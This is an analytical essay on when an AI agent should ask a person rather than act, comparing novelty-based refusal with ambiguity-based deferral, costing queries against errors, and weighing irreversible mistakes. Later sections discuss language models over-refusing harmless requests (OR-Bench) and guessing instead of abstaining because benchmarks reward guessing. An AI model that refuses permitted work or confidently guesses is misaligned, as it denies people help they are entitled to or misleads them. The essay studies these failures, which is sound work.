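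Whether a novelty rule refuses a plan can depend on whether it compares whole plans or individual steps. An agent that knows 100 kinds of action can arrange them into $10^{20}$ sequences of ten, so almost every plan of that length is new as a whole, even if every step is familiar. But approving every plan made of familiar steps isn't safe. For example, mixing bleach and ammonia produces a poisonous gas, even though people often clean with each of them separately.

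A designer could instead compare a plan's effects with the effects of earlier plans:

| What the rule compares | Refuting the hypothesis | Mixing bleach and ammonia |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | familiar | familiar |
| The whole plan | unfamiliar | unfamiliar |
| Effects on the surroundings | familiar (computer use and a document) | unfamiliar (poisonous gas) |

Only comparing effects both allows the mathematics and stops the cleaner. It also fits Arbital's conservative planning, which isn't meant to cripple a system's abilities. Arbital says a conservative system might keep using options like those already approved even when many new ones open up, and counts this as an advantage. It is one for a system that might make poisonous burritos, but the new options may be the reason to use a system that does mathematics.

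Comparing effects requires the system to predict what an unfamiliar plan will do, and its predictions may be least accurate for such plans. A familiar effect can also have unfamiliar consequences. For example, producing a document is a familiar effect, but the document could contain an algorithm that breaks the codes protecting bank transfers.

### Counting the questions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps a day, of which 20% are unfamiliar, and its hypotheses disagree on 2% of all steps. Under a novelty rule that refers every unfamiliar step to a person, the agent asks 2,000 questions a day, compared with 200 under ambiguity-based deferral. If each answer takes two minutes, one person can answer 240 questions in an eight-hour day. The novelty rule therefore requires more than eight full-time reviewers, while deferral requires less than one.

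The 2% is an assumption, and the comparison depends heavily on it. If 100 of the 200 disputed steps are also unfamiliar, the hypotheses agree about the other 1,900 unfamiliar steps. A richer set of hypotheses might disagree about 90% of the unfamiliar steps, or 1,800. Adding the 100 familiar steps in dispute would raise the number of questions from 200 to 1,900. If the set contained every possible rule, deferral would save no questions compared with refusing every unfamiliar step.

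Under either rule, an agent can also ask fewer questions over time. If it defers when hypotheses disagree, an answer about one disputed step can eliminate hypotheses that caused many other disputes. If it refuses unfamiliar inputs, it can add each approved step to its set of familiar ones. If the 2,000 unfamiliar steps were of only 50 kinds, 50 answers might be enough, as long as the distance measure put steps of the same kind close together. A research agent that keeps trying new things would benefit less than an agent that processes invoices.

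### When going ahead is worth the risk

Whether those questions are worth asking depends on what a mistake costs. Chow's work on classifiers that can refuse led to a simple rule. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the system is wrong about input $x$, $c$ the cost of an error and $q$ the cost of a query. Going ahead costs $p(x)\,c$ on average, so if the person who answers is always right, the system should go ahead when

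$$p(x) < \frac{q}{c}.$$

If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a penalty of $d$, a classifier with accurate probabilities minimizes its expected penalty by answering when the most likely label has a probability above $1 - d$.

If an error costs as much as 1,000 queries, the break-even error rate is 0.1%. For the 1,900 daily steps that are unfamiliar but on which the hypotheses agree, the costs are as follows, measured in queries:

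| Error rate on these steps | Errors per day | Daily cost of going ahead | Daily cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.19 | 190 | 1,900 |
| 0.1% | 1.9 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 19 | 19,000 | 1,900 |

Reviewers make mistakes too, which makes asking less attractive. If reviewers are wrong 0.5% of the time and their errors are just as serious, the break-even rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless steps in a row may also stop reading carefully.

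The designer has to know the error rate to use the rule. About 3,000 checked steps without an error would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. This agent produces that many unfamiliar, agreed steps in less than two days, so the designer could quickly learn whether asking is necessary by having the agent ask about everything at first. The result would hold only while the agent kept meeting the same kinds of unfamiliar input.

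Relying on the average error rate can also lead us to miss a better policy. Suppose 99% of these steps carry no risk and the other 1% go wrong one time in ten. The average error rate is 0.1%, the break-even point, so asking about all of them is no better or worse than asking about none. But asking only about the risky 1% would prevent every error with a hundredth as many questions as asking about them all. A novelty score may be more useful as one piece of evidence about $p(x)$ than as a cut-off that alone determines whether to ask.

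Mathematics is an extreme case because most mistakes there do so little harm. Fortnow notes that the AI behind OpenAI's October release solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. A failed attempt wastes computing time, but a proof checker can catch a wrong proof before anyone relies on it, so attempting a problem is worthwhile even when the system will probably fail.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

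The agent can accept far fewer errors when they are permanent. If undoing a mistake takes ten queries, the agent can go ahead with an error rate of up to 10%. If a permanent mistake is as bad as having to make a million queries, the break-even rate is one in a million. Showing that the agent meets this standard would take about 3 million checked steps without an error. The agent would need more than four years to encounter that many unfamiliar steps on which its hypotheses agree.

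Small risks also add up. If an agent takes 1,900 steps a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster within a year is about 50%. At the same rate, an agent whose mistakes are easy to reverse would need one minor correction every year or two. If a disaster destroys the agent's ability to continue, or people's ability to correct the agent, later good results can't make up for the loss.

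The case for refusing everything unfamiliar is strongest when a mistake would be permanent. The hypotheses may all share that mistake, and protection against it is worth a needless question. Waiting also keeps the choice open, since a person can approve the step tomorrow but can't undo it once it has destroyed the only copy of a database.

Refusing can also do permanent harm. A patient may die while a system waits for a doctor, so the harm from a query includes the harm from the delay. The rule still applies, but following it no longer automatically means being cautious.

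A designer could apply the novelty rule only to steps that are hard to undo, and use ambiguity-based deferral for the rest. If 1% of the 1,900 unfamiliar steps on which the agent's hypotheses agree are hard to undo, the agent would ask 19 questions on top of the 200 it already asks under deferral, and one reviewer could still answer them all. But the agent must recognise which steps are hard to undo, and its hypotheses may share a mistake about this. Restricting what the agent can reach, for example by giving it a copy of the database instead of the original, avoids relying on its judgement.

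### Language models that answer too often or too seldom

Language models refuse for several reasons, and only some involve novelty. An unfamiliar question, such as an open problem in mathematics, may have an answer that the model can find. An unanswerable question lacks necessary information, such as "How long will the journey take?" without a destination. A forbidden request may be easy to fulfil, but the developers don't want the model to fulfil it.

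With unanswerable questions, models' usual failure is answering too often. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including ones with missing details, false premises and unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training emphasises. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem.

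A novelty rule would probably not help much with these questions. A school arithmetic problem with one number missing looks like thousands that the model can solve. Deferral fits better because different guesses about the missing number lead to different answers.

Questions about obscure facts are closer to the unfamiliar kind, since the model may have seen the answer rarely or never. OpenAI's 2025 summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, compares two models on a set of such questions:

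| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini. But if the penalty is 1 for an abstention and $c$ for an error, o4-mini's average penalty per question is $0.01 + 0.75c$, compared with $0.52 + 0.26c$ for GPT-5-thinking-mini. GPT-5-thinking-mini is the better choice if the penalty for an error is more than about 4% higher than the penalty for an abstention.

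Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above $t$, which is Chow's rule applied to exam scoring. If an error is as bad as 1,000 queries, the threshold would be 99.9% and the penalty 999 points.

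Models that refuse harmful requests can also refuse too many harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on harmless requests that sound harmful, as a question about killing a frozen computer program might. Models that refused more of the truly harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

Filters trained only on safe text can also refuse harmless text because it is unfamiliar, as Chen and colleagues showed by testing with harmless text from unfamiliar sources. Such a filter can refuse little harmless text in tests whose harmless examples resemble its training data, but refuse much more from people who write about something else.

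### Who has to wait

Those people may belong to particular groups. Suppose 90% of a training set comes from one group and 10% from another, and the cut-off refuses 5% of inputs like those in training. If it refuses 2% of the larger group, it refuses 32% of the smaller one, so nearly a third of the smaller group has to wait for a person or go without an answer. A bound on average refusals, like the one for PQ learners, doesn't prevent this. A limit of 1% would allow a system to refuse every member of a group that makes up 1% of the training distribution.

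Ambiguity-based deferral can also defer more often for some groups than others, because the hypotheses may disagree more about a group with few training examples. But these deferrals would at least prompt questions whose answers could settle the disagreement.

Refusing more often can also make accuracy more unequal across groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let classifiers abstain when their confidence was low. Across five image and text datasets, this could raise average accuracy while widening the gap between groups. For some groups, accuracy on the remaining answers fell. This can happen when a classifier relies on a misleading feature, because it may be wrong with high confidence when that feature fails. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstaining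 improved accuracy for every group.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their own method when it would refuse some groups of people more often than others. Their example is software that infers gender from photographs of faces. Commercial versions were highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because developers had trained them mostly on lighter-skinned faces. A system that refused those photographs would make fewer errors but still serve the same people badly. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse training data even if it costs more, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.
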